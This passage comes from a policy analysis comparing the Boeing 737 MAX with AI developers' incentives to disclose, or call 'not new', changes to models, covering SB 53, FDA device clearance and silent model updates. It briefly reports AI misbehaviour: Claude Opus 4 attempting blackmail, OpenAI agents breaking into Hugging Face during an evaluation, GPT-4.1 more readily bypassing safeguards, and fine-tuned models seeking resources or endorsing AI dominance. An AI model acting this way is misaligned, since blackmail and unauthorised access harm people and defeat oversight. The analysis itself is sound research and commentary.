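Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia developed models with costs of this kind. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises two of Verrecchia's findings. A higher fixed cost raises the threshold for disclosure, and more precise information lowers it, because withholding precise information does a firm more harm. That may help explain why companies find it easy to leave out vague doubts. The GPT-4o testers' feeling that something was slightly off was much less precise than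 a measured rate of flattery would have been.

Jovanovic concludes that markets produce too much disclosure, and he finds no support for making it compulsory. In the worked example, four-fifths of the sellers spend 0.1 each on disclosure, yet buyers pay the same total as they would if every seller stayed silent. The spending is wasteful because it only changes which sellers receive the money. But Jovanovic warns that his result seems to depend on the assumption that sellers cannot lie. The example also leaves out any use for information beyond setting a price. A pilot who knows about MCAS, for instance, has a better chance of recognising a failure in flight.

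### When silence may be innocent

A seller may also stay silent because it has nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would change the share price but not future earnings. In his model, investors cannot be sure the manager has any information to withhold.

Suppose that half of all sellers do not know the quality of their products and that disclosure is free. The uninformed sellers have to stay silent, and their products average 0.5. Informed sellers stay silent only if their quality is below t, so their silent products average t/2. The price of a silent product is the average across both groups, weighted by their size:

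(½ × ½ + ½ × t × t/2) ÷ (½ + ½ × t) = (1 + t²) ÷ (2 + 2t)

An informed seller at the threshold would receive t by disclosing, so this price must equal t:

2t + 2t² = 1 + t²

t² + 2t − 1 = 0

t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41

Informed sellers in the bottom 41% can therefore stay silent and pass as uninformed, so even an almost worthless product sells for 0.41. Making uninformed sellers rarer helps less than one might expect, because the threshold is still about 0.24 when only one seller in ten is uninformed.

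The seller in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* behaves in much the same way. Its tests are occasionally inconclusive, so it announces good results and passes off bad ones as inconclusive by staying silent. AI developers can easily do this because outsiders seldom know which tests they have run. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy in GPT-4o, but users could not have known whether it lacked a test or was withholding an embarrassing result. Aviation regulators can demand particular tests, so manufacturers can less plausibly claim ignorance.

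In this example, a law that made sellers publish every test result but did not make them test would remove their incentive to test. Without the law, an uninformed seller gets 0.41, but it would get 0.59 on average if it could test its product for free and publish only a good result. With the law, buyers would know that silent sellers were uninformed and would pay them 0.5, which is also what a seller could expect on average from testing and publishing.

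### Customers who do not know what to ask

The buyers discussed so far have known there was something to ask about. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson studied *shrouded attributes*, features such as the price of printer ink that some customers overlook when they choose a product. If one company sells a cheap printer with expensive ink, a rival could advertise its own cheaper ink. But customers who learn to think about ink may then buy the cheap printer and print less, so the rival would gain nothing by educating them. Competition may therefore not lead sellers to reveal a shrouded attribute.

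Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, reach a related conclusion about a monopolist whose product may have harmful effects. Only some customers know that such effects are possible. The larger the unaware group, the less likely the firm is to disclose, since disclosure would alert people who had not been worried.

This fits chatbots better than airliners. An airline employs specialists to examine a purchase, but few ChatGPT users would think to ask whether a new version was more likely to endorse a bad decision. A competitor that advertised a less flattering model might make them suspicious of all chatbots, including its own. Some people in aviation were also unaware of changes, but they were mostly pilots, who could not ask about a function missing from their manual.

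### Speaking to two audiences

A company may want investors to think its prospects are excellent and a trade union to think they are poor. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons analysed conflicts like this for claims that cost nothing to make and that nobody can verify. The company can exaggerate to each audience in private, but a public statement that pleases one will hurt it with the other, so speaking publicly can make it more believable. It can also make the company less believable, if it would have been honest with one audience in private but has a reason to mislead when the other is listening.

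Boeing faced little conflict over MCAS because both it and its airline customers wanted the FAA to require little training. It could also advertise the plane's lower fuel burn to everyone, since that did not imply that pilots needed simulator training. An AI developer would find it harder to advertise a model as a breakthrough while telling a regulator that it is a routine update.

The table below shows how presenting each change openly would probably affect the seller. The entries are judgements based on the two cases, and nobody has measured these effects.

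| Change | Buyers | Regulators | Pilots or users | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX capability: lower fuel burn | Large gain | Little added cost | Little effect | Gain from expected orders |
| MAX behaviour: MCAS | Loss if it means more training | Large cost from review and training | Demands for training | Loss if it delays sales |
| MAX safety: the 2012 simulator result | Doubts about the design | Large cost if it forces a redesign | Demands for training | Loss |
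| AI capability: a record test score | Large gain | Small cost unless it triggers duties | Gain | Gain |
| AI behaviour: a new manner | Mixed, as tastes differ | Small cost | Mixed, and many do not ask | Little effect |
| AI safety: reasoning that is harder to monitor | Loss among careful buyers | Possible cost | Few notice | Uncertain |

### One rule for both industries

A seller that follows the third premise presents a change as new if the added revenue would exceed the added cost of having it classed as new. Suppose a maker has an order for 200 aircraft and must pay the airline $1 million per aircraft if pilots need simulator training, a sum borrowed from the Southwest contract. A training requirement would cost the maker $200 million. If calling the software new made that requirement 10 percentage points more likely, the expected cost would be $20 million. The airline would pay nothing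 extra for software meant to make the aircraft handle like the old model, so the maker would call it an old function.

Suppose an AI developer expects that announcing a new model will bring in $200 million in extra sales and add $2 million in paperwork costs. It announces the model as new, but it may still say very little about a change in the model's manner, because publicizing that change would bring in little money and could put some customers off.

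The same rule can therefore produce both patterns. Boeing and OpenAI both had good reason to publicise a headline improvement, such as lower fuel burn or a higher score. They differed more in how much they stood to lose if a product was classed as new. This potential loss gave Boeing a strong motive to downplay MCAS, while OpenAI merely had little motive to explain how GPT-4o's behaviour had changed.

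The rule assumes that everyone in a company agrees and cares only about the next sale. Grossman deliberately leaves out repeat business to make the case for silence as strong as possible. But a customer who discovers one omission may distrust the company's next announcement. Professional norms may also lead engineers or safety researchers to insist on publishing something that sales staff would rather leave out. Immediate sales alone don't easily explain why Anthropic published its account of attempted blackmail by Claude Opus 4.

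A company that expects to be held liable for withholding information also has a reason to disclose it, even if customers would not reward disclosure. But neither penalties nor norms can make a company disclose something it has not noticed, such as the cockpit fault that Boeing missed in 2015. Incentives may explain why a company did not look harder, but some of these failures are probably just mistakes.

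### What happens when novelty becomes expensive

If the rule is roughly right, AI developers will begin to understate novelty once novelty triggers costly duties. In the invented example, the developer calls its model new as long as the extra duties cost less than $200 million. At $250 million, it would be better off if the regulator treated the model as a version of the old one, so it might keep the old name or divide one large change into several small updates. A duty that applied equally to new and old models would give the developer no reason to do this, because only the difference in the cost of duties matters.

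Developers would still want to advertise capability to customers, and regulators can see those advertisements. Understatement should therefore be most common where the duty depends on something customers rarely ask about, such as the amount of computing used in training or a change in behaviour, and less common where it depends on a test score featured at the top of the launch post. If developers regularly volunteered for expensive duties, that would be evidence against the prediction. OpenAI's decision to class Astra as "Critical" is only a partial example, because the label also helped to advertise the model.

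## When AI developers say a model is not new

A company has a reason to call a product old if calling it new would bring expensive duties. No AI developer in 2025 faced a duty as costly as simulator training for thousands of pilots, but safety documents take work to produce and can contain bad news. That spring, OpenAI and Google each used a label to explain why a heavily advertised model had less documentation than critics expected.

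### GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), the company said the model beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming, but did not publish a system card (a safety report) for it. "Frontier model" is a loose term for one of the most capable models of its time. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was "not a frontier model".

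OpenAI gave fuller reasons in May, when it added the model to ChatGPT. *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports the company's argument that GPT-4.1 introduced no new kinds of input or output, such as sound, and no new ways of interacting with the model. OpenAI held that more capable models needed fuller safety reporting.

That is a sensible argument if the purpose of a system card is to warn of new dangers, since a model with few new capabilities is unlikely to create one. It works less well for changes in behaviour. CyberScoop reported that in a test by SplxAI, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI sells tests that attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, so it has an interest in finding problems, but OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1 against which anyone could check the result, although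 it had published them for earlier fine-tuned models.

*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) explained that Google publishes technical reports only for models that it considers past the experimental stage. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March as its most capable model yet, claiming that it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins" (Fortune, 2025). The model card followed on 16 April, about three weeks later.

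In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. By calling the model a preview, Google put off the full account of a model that the public could already use. In the April version of the card, it also promised regular reports on tests for dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". On 9 May, Google replaced that promise in the card's opening passage with a statement that it might update model cards from time to time.

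Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page card "meager", according to Fortune. Google told the magazine that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its public commitments on safety reporting. The longer report seems to have appeared in late June, three months after the launch. By August, British lawmakers were accusing the company of a breach of trust (Fortune, 2025). Google replied that its models go through rigorous checks, including tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

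A small change in version number does not always mean less safety documentation. The name GPT-5.1 suggested a minor update to GPT-5, but OpenAI still published new safety results in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. By then, the company had added tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations with users who show signs of psychosis or mania. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o had lacked this sort of behaviour testing. A developer that wanted to skip it for GPT-5.1 could have used the name as an excuse.

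### What counts as new in law

In 2025, OpenAI and Google applied their own disclosure triggers. California has had two legal triggers since January 2026, and the European Union takes a different approach.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one.

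OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1 would not work under this definition, because a model's status depends on how much computing went into it, not on whether its developer has something better. OpenAI has not published that figure for GPT-4.1, so outsiders cannot tell whether the law would have covered it. The word "preview" might not help Google either. Giving a model to outsiders does not count as deployment if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it, but a developer would have trouble applying that exception to a preview it was advertising to the public as its best model.

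SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to explain, in a published safety framework, how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. OpenAI (2026) announced its framework for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May. Boeing proposed a level of pilot training, but the FAA made the decision. Under SB 53, the developer both writes the test and applies it, though the public can read the test.

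According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts of the law would have given the state's Attorney General power to make rules about its definitions. The final version only requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature each year. The department's review covers the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers subject to the law, but not the term "substantially modified."

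California's other law, AB 2013, has no computing threshold. It requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data before they release a system or, as CalMatters summarises it, "a substantial modification" to one. AB 2013 does define the phrase, as a new version, release or other update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, expressly including the results of retraining and fine-tuning.

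The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run. Everything the developer does to it afterwards, even after release, counts as part of the same model, and the developer has to keep the model's technical documents up to date throughout. As a rule of thumb, a different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

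### One update under three rules

Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and hundreds of millions of people use it. The developer then runs a short round of post-training that takes 10^23 operations, or 0.05% of the original amount. Scores on capability tests barely change, but the model becomes much more likely to agree with its users.

| Rule | Is the updated model new? | What the developer must do if the rule applies |
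|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if it meets the developer's own published test for a substantial modification | Publish a transparency report |
| AB 2013 | Probably, as a material change in functionality or performance | Post documentation about training data |
| EU guidelines | No, it is the same model | Keep the existing technical documents current |

The updated model is still a frontier model under SB 53, because the total has risen to 2 × 10^26 + 0.001 × 10^26, or 2.001 × 10^26 operations. A developer cannot escape the threshold by dividing its training into small rounds. It may still be able to keep each round below its own standard for a substantial modification, and SB 53 does not specify whether several small changes add up to a large one. If the developer tests for new dangerous capabilities, it will probably miss an update that makes the model more flattering. Even if the update did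 trigger a report, the developer would have to summarise only catastrophic risks, which do not include flattery.

AB 2013 is the most likely of the three to cover the update, although a developer could argue that changing a model's manner does not change its functionality or performance. The resulting document would describe the training data. If the developer had trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the document might have to mention them. That would be a useful clue for a specialist, but no one would learn from it that the model now agreed with users too easily.

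Another company would need about 6.7 × 10^25 operations to reach the European one-third threshold, about 670 times as many as this update used. The threshold is irrelevant to the original developer, which has the same duty to maintain documents whether the model is new or old, so it gains little by calling the update minor. But those documents are for regulators and businesses that build on the model, and a person chatting with it would not see them.

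None of the three rules would require the developer to tell its users what had changed. The amount of computing is easy to measure but doesn't reliably show how a model will behave. The broader tests depend on the words "substantial" and "material", which the developer is the first to interpret.

### Equivalent to the regulator, novel to everyone else

Since 1976, makers of medical devices in the United States have faced higher regulatory costs when a device counts as new. The maker of a moderate-risk device can use the 510(k) procedure to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. For decades, a device that failed this test automatically went into the highest risk class and needed full premarket approval. Lewin (2012), in *Medical Device Innovation in America*, estimates that clinical trials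 for that route cost $15 million to $20 million and take four to five years.

Aboy, Crespo and Stern (2024), in *Beyond the 510(k)*, conclude that this gave makers an incentive to describe devices as the same "independently of the degree of novelty". In one of their examples, the FDA cleared a modern digital cough detector with a medical magnetic tape recorder as its predicate. Each newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next, so later devices can differ greatly from the original. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how significantly altered and even novel devices have been cleared as equivalent in this way.

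In 1997 Congress created the De Novo procedure, which lets the FDA put a novel device in a low or moderate risk class without full approval. At first a maker could use it only after failing the equivalence test, and until 2012 the FDA rarely received more than ten requests a year. Congress then let makers apply directly, and the FDA received more than 20 requests every year from 2013 to 2022. From 2017 onwards, 97% of requests were direct. Makers became more willing to call a device new when the law made this easier, as the incentive theory predicts, though the growth of digital health products may account for some of the increase in requests.

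| Route, figures from Aboy and colleagues | Average number per year since 2017 | Average review time |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k), equivalent to an older device | 2,929 | 150 days |
| De Novo, new type of device | 26 | 338 days |
| Premarket approval | 34 | 399 days |

Aboy and colleagues warn against reading too much into the gap between 2,929 and 26. A new category needs only one De Novo decision, and every similar device after that can honestly claim equivalence. Unfamiliar devices presumably take longer to review under any procedure, so the extra 188 days are not purely a penalty for admitting novelty.

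A maker may also want to patent the same device, which requires the invention to be novel and not obvious. Lewin found that courts mostly see no contradiction in a maker claiming equivalence to the FDA and novelty in a patent. The FDA compares the safety and effectiveness of two whole products, whereas a patent court compares particular technical features, so a stairlift can be as safe as its competitors and still contain an invention. The claim of equivalence can therefore be technically accurate, as Boeing's description of MCAS was.

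But when a company describes a product differently to two agencies, each description can also be evidence against the other. Bruno, a stairlift maker, applied for a patent in November 1991 and told the FDA the following April that its product was "similar in design and function" to two competitors' stairlifts. The patent dispute centered on a competing product that Bruno had disclosed to the FDA but not to the patent office. According to MD+DI, a trade magazine, Bruno eventually conceded that its patent was invalid and paid its opponent's legal fees. In 2022, according to Mondaq, the patent office issued guidance reminding applicants that what they tell the FDA may matter to their patents.

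Companies also sometimes describe a product differently to buyers and to the regulator. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the marketing of 119 software-heavy devices with the official summaries from their FDA clearance between November 2021 and March 2022. The two agreed for 96 devices. For 15 (12.6%), the marketing claimed AI or used related terms although the FDA summary mentioned no AI capability, and for another eight it hinted at AI with words like "smart". One advertisement said an ultrasound machine had "cutting-edge AI and advanced robotics", while the summary described a system for measuring blood flow in the brain.

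In the study, about one maker in eight advertised AI to buyers but did not mention it in its summary for the regulator. The study measured mentions of AI, which are only a rough substitute for novelty, and a word as ordinary as "algorithm" could be enough to count against a device. It also did not investigate motive. The summaries have no fixed format, so some makers may simply have left AI out.

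Developers may not need to hide a new algorithm. Aboy and colleagues point out that the equivalence review concentrates on hardware, such as materials and energy use, so a device can pass with entirely different software from its predicate. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 668 of the 691 devices on the FDA's AI list up to 2023 had come through 510(k) and 20 through De Novo.

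### The evidence on motive

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI and Google behaved more like these device makers than like Boeing. Each presented its model to customers as a clear advance but used a more modest label to explain the missing documents. It is unclear whether they chose the labels in order to publish less. An internal Boeing record from 2013 shows employees connecting the description of MCAS with the cost of certification and training. No comparable internal record from an AI developer has become public, and Boeing's became public only after two crashes and a congressional investigation.

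More innocent explanations fit the public facts about as well. OpenAI may have thought that a system card for a model that was not its most capable would contain nothing important. Both companies were also competing to release models quickly, and waiting for a document delays a launch even if nobody objects to its contents. Google has said that it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. If so, the preview label mainly let Google postpone the writing and saved it very little testing.

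Fear of bad publicity is a plausible motive in general, and Goldman worried about its effect after the headlines about Claude Opus 4 and blackmail. But that episode came in May 2025, too late to have influenced either launch. The same month, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a public site about how it tests its models. A company trying to avoid attention to safety would be unlikely to do that.

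These cases also test the prediction only weakly, because system cards were voluntary and inexpensive by aviation standards. SB 53 provides a better test. If legal duties make developers understate novelty, developers should increasingly release large changes under old model names and without transparency reports. Showing this would require a count of model updates since January 2026 and an independent measure of how much each one changed the model. Nobody appears to have published such data.

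### When OpenAI chose the higher category

OpenAI has twice accepted extra duties by placing a model in a higher risk category. Its Preparedness Framework sorts models by how much harm they could help to cause, and higher categories call for stronger safeguards. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cybersecurity as a precaution, the first of its models in that category. In August it said it could not rule out the top category, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it placed the model there.

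The first decision may have burdened OpenAI less than it seems. Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without keeping to its own safety commitments, which SB 53 had by then made legally binding. If the claim is right, OpenAI accepted the label without meeting all the obligations that came with it.

The expense is easier to believe in Astra's case. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that stronger security for training and testing its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that the safeguards used a meaningful amount of computing. This is the company's own account, and it has not published a sum. But customers could see some of the effects, because OpenAI also slowed Astra's release and limited what the public version would do.

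OpenAI had other reasons to accept it. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity evaluation. After that, a low rating for the company's next model would have been hard to defend. Stricter rules could also hurt competitors more than OpenAI itself. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that the requirements OpenAI wanted California to adopt would push costs onto smaller developers. Aboy and colleagues describe a similar opportunity for device makers, since the first company through the De Novo procedure can argue for testing standards that later entrants must meet. Apple ran a clinical study with 602 people for its electrocardiogram app, and follow-on products also need clinical testing.

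The two classifications still count against the simplest version of the prediction, in which a developer always chooses the least burdensome label. They are easier to reconcile with the version that accounts for what customers want, since both models' skill at programming and hacking was part of what OpenAI was selling. That version would be harder to defend if a developer put its model in a burdensome category because of something no customer wants, such as a tendency to flatter people or hide its reasoning.

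## Which aviation lessons hold for AI

Boeing gained by making the MAX seem familiar, while AI developers usually gain by making a model seem new. Only some lessons of the MAX depend on that difference. Every lesson relies on a fact about aircraft, pilots or regulators, and applies to AI only if something similar is true in AI.

The lesson that carries over most easily is that sellers consider the consequences when they choose how to describe a product. In aviation, this was because the FAA could require more training for a function it regarded as new. AI labels also have consequences, as with GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview, but an AI seller may prefer to describe a product as either old or new.

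### Who needs to know

Pilots need to know how an aircraft's behaviour has changed because they may have only seconds to respond when, for example, they feel the nose drop. Chatbot users normally have more time, but they may get no sign that anything has changed. If a chatbot starts to flatter someone, they may simply enjoy the conversation.

The need is clearest for organisations that use a model to make decisions about people. Facchini (2026) points out in *Auditing a Moving Target* that since 2023 New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and that the result serves as evidence for up to a year. If the model changes in the second month, the employer may spend the rest of the year relying on an audit of the earlier version.

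Developers often don't disclose how their models' behaviour has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight kept public release notes, mostly about launches and prices. No more than four documented changes in behaviour between versions, and only two marked which changes affected safety. One researcher did the scoring and another checked the evidence, so a few scores may be arguable, but the gap between eight and two is wide enough to support the claim that developers announce new models more readily than changes in behaviour.

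A business can respond to a new version number by rerunning its tests, but the number doesn't help a ChatGPT user, who could use a plain warning that the new model agrees with people too easily. None of the seven companies that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated version of a model the chatbot was using.

### Small changes that interact

The US rule for changed aircraft makes the manufacturer reassess the parts it has altered and the parts those changes affect. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019) found that this approach worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects. Changes can interact because an aircraft's systems share sensors, controls and a crew.

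The parts of a language model are even harder to separate. The same set of learned numbers produces its computer code, its medical advice and its tone. OpenAI's combined changes to GPT-4o are one example. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a stranger one, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humanity. Such answers can be rare. When Dickson repeated the training on nine open models, 0.68% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% without the training.

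Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more likely to choose options that expanded their own resources and to comply with harmful requests. Correct advice had a much smaller effect. The lesson about interacting changes applies more strongly to AI than to aircraft because even one narrow change can have side effects on unrelated behavior, though better training data seems to reduce them.

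### Fragments and the whole

Another lesson is that when a large approval is divided among many people and documents, a regulator can receive all the relevant information and still not understand the system as a whole. The MAX is only a partial example, because Boeing withheld the 2012 simulator result. But the FAA did know about MCAS, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review asked whether poor communication had helped hide how MCAS grew from a fairly mild system into a much more aggressive one.

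AI products have plenty of documentation but seldom a regulator whose job is to put it together. Outsiders who try to do so cannot always tell which version of a model each document covers, as Abraham and Bucknall found with GPT-5. OpenAI's system card reported safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Businesses could buy access to a version with a date in its name, but the card did not specify which dated version OpenAI had tested. The company's usage policy covered the whole service rather than a particular version. An auditor with all this information could still not know whether the published results described the model on sale.

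None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to check that a model was the same one the company had tested. Anthropic came closest, by naming the fixed version it had tested. The obstacle does not seem to be technical. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that the model is bit-for-bit identical. The aviation lesson still holds for AI, but the link between separate pieces of information is often missing.

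### Training and retesting

Boeing designed the MAX to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. Most AI users have no required training, so this lesson largely does not apply to ordinary chatbots.

Businesses that build on a model are a harder case, because they need to test their own product again when the model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial with several versions of Anthropic's Claude. One version wrote JavaScript when asked for Python. Another wrapped its output in extra data the prompt had not requested. A person could work around either fault, but software expecting a fixed format might stop working. One database function passed all its tests one day and failed a safety check the next. The provider may have changed something in between, or the model's answers may just vary.

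A business can store a set of typical requests and run them on both versions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines a simple measure of drift for cases where the system must choose an outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person:

drift = requests with a different outcome ÷ requests tested

Suppose 30 out of 1,000 stored requests now have a different outcome. Drift is then 3%, and staff have 30 cases to inspect. If the stored requests are typical and the business handles 50,000 a day, about 1,500 requests a day will have a different outcome. Some of those changes may be improvements. If a request still gets an answer but the answer is now wrong, drift doesn't count it, so the business has to check accuracy separately.

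*AI Assurance* (2026) recommends running such tests continuously, since providers do not always announce their updates. In its example, a travel assistant is instructed to list non-stop flights first but occasionally fails to do so after an unannounced update. Ordinary monitoring would miss the fault because nothing crashes.

The need for retesting gives developers some reason to make a new model look like the old one. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for compatibility across ten documented releases in 19 months, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Customers did not have to edit their software, much as a shared type rating saves pilots from qualifying again. But no body checks whether two models are similar enough to share a name, as an FAA board does for aircraft that share a rating. DeepSeek listed the releases publicly, so it did not conceal them, but a customer who never read the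 list might not have known there was anything to retest.

The incentive is still much weaker than Boeing's. Facchini examined six providers' terms and documentation and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model, let alone one like Southwest's that made the seller pay for a change. Customers pay for retesting themselves. Many can postpone it by choosing a dated version, but only until the provider retires that version, so the provider largely decides when they retest. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models, with exceptions for safety and compliance. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for a dated version of GPT-4.1, without explaining why.

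### Written rules and learned behaviour

Boeing's engineers wrote the rules that MCAS followed, so Boeing could have told pilots exactly when the system would act, how far it would move the stabilizer and whether it would act again. Even with written rules, it was much harder to predict what a crew would do when a faulty sensor set off MCAS and several alarms together.

An AI developer is in a weaker position because training produces no comparable list of rules. The developer knows which examples and rewards it used, but has to learn how the trained model behaves by testing it.

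Some parts of an AI product are much closer to MCAS. A developer can publish the system prompt and show which words it changed. It can also announce the date of a new safety filter, as Anthropic did in July 2026 when it redeployed its Fable 5 model with a new filter and the same weights. A filter is often a learned model too, so even a precise announcement may leave its effects uncertain. But the difficulty of understanding learned models does not excuse a developer for failing to mention such a change.

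*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at distinguishing prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. GPT-4's decline was partly a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability, because the model had become less likely to work through a problem step by step when asked.

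Those models are long out of date, but newer ones also drift. Facchini had models decide how much to invest in a startup, changing only the founder's name and university. Facchini sent the same prompts to a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026, with 5,400 calls each time. The advantage of an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, and the advantage of a French name fell from 0.30 to zero. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, both figures moved much less.

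A joint test of nine such effects found a significant change over the year (p = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest test, so the evidence for an overall change is stronger than the evidence for a change in any particular bias. The cause is unknown. OpenAI warns in its documentation that changes to its infrastructure can alter a model's output, but does not record one that explains this result.

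*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a dated version of GPT-4o judged other AI agents. The experiment gave an average effect of 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026, and exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update "the only plausible explanation". That seems too confident. The researchers checked that the procedure and model name were the same, but eight exact zeros could also come from a software fault.

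A model's scores usually drift less over time than they differ from other models' scores. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compared the scores that chatbots gave to the same items over several weeks. Over 25 days, the scores that Gemini and three configurations of Claude gave to presidential actions changed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. On any one day, these models' scores differed from the others' by 0.67 to 0.88 points. Some of the change over time was probably ordinary variation, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently twice in a row.

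Kaplan's method tries to separate real drift from this variation. He first measures the noise by comparing two sets of answers from an unchanged model, which should show no difference on average. He then trains the model on known amounts of harmful advice to find the smallest shift the test can detect. With a modest number of questions, the test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

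Even a careful test can miss a change in a model's behavior if it runs the model in the wrong setting. One of Kaplan's models could reason before it answered. It behaved normally with reasoning switched on, even after training in which three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it behaved worse as the harmful share rose, in line with measurements of its internal activity. Kaplan used small models and caused the change deliberately, so the result may not apply to commercial systems. But it shows how a developer could test a model honestly, find no problem and sell it to customers who turn reasoning off to save money.

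Given these limits, an AI developer should not be blamed for failing to report a change it could not have found. It should still disclose how it trained the model, which behaviours it tested and how large a change those tests could have missed.

### What a slow design buys

Reluctance to change can make a product safer. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, starts from a puzzle about how regulators can know that a new airliner is safe. They expect each critical system to run for an average of a billion hours before it fails. A single test unit would have to run for more than 114,000 years to demonstrate this. Engineers instead test duplicate parts and multiply the results. If each of two independent parts has a 0.0001 chance of failing in a given period, the chance that both fail is:

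0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

The calculation works only if the failures are independent, and a flock of birds can hit two engines at once. Downer argues that no test or model represents the world accurately enough to support such extreme figures. Yet most airliners have turned out to be about as reliable as regulators predicted.

His explanation is that regulators are really judging earlier aircraft. New airliners closely resemble old ones, which have made an enormous number of flights, and the industry investigates failures to learn what its tests missed. After two de Havilland Comets crashed in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that rectangular windows had caused fractures at the corners. Pressure tests had not revealed the problem. Airliners now have rounded windows. Such lessons are often specific to a design, so many no longer apply if manufacturers change the design too much.

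To keep this advantage, manufacturers delayed using electronic flight controls and composite materials until military aircraft had flown with them for decades, even though both promised to save fuel. Downer notes that they then marketed both as radical innovations. Aircraft makers therefore also advertise novelty, but in these cases air forces had already tried the technology.

Downer uses Concorde to show what happens when a manufacturer abandons the familiar design. It made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, which Downer says made it at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. A rate based on one crash is very uncertain, and the usual 95% range runs from about one crash in 2 million flights to one in 9,000. Even the lowest rate in that range is worse than the one fatal crash in 2.5 to 3 million flights that the Joint Authorities Technical Review gives for airliners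 worldwide, but that figure comes from a later and safer period. Concorde was probably less safe than conventional airliners, but it is hard to say by how much.

Downer also discusses scholars who see less of a puzzle. Vincenti argued that engineers want something useful and do not need perfect knowledge, and Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer accepts this for most products, but says a claim about a billion hours leaves no room for small errors. Slayton and Spinardi present a stronger objection, having found that many aviation engineers regard composites as a radical innovation. If those engineers are right, the industry can absorb a radical change safely. Downer answers that this shows only how conservative their idea of "radical" is. He may be right, given the decades of military use of composites, but his theory becomes hard to disprove if he can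 reclassify any safe innovation as a modest one.

Old designs have a safety benefit, so regulators have good reason to trust a familiar aircraft. A manufacturer therefore saves money when a changed aircraft counts as familiar, which helps explain Boeing's incentive to present its changes as minor. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer writes that regulators could never perfectly define a "light modification", so they depended partly on manufacturers to use the category honestly.

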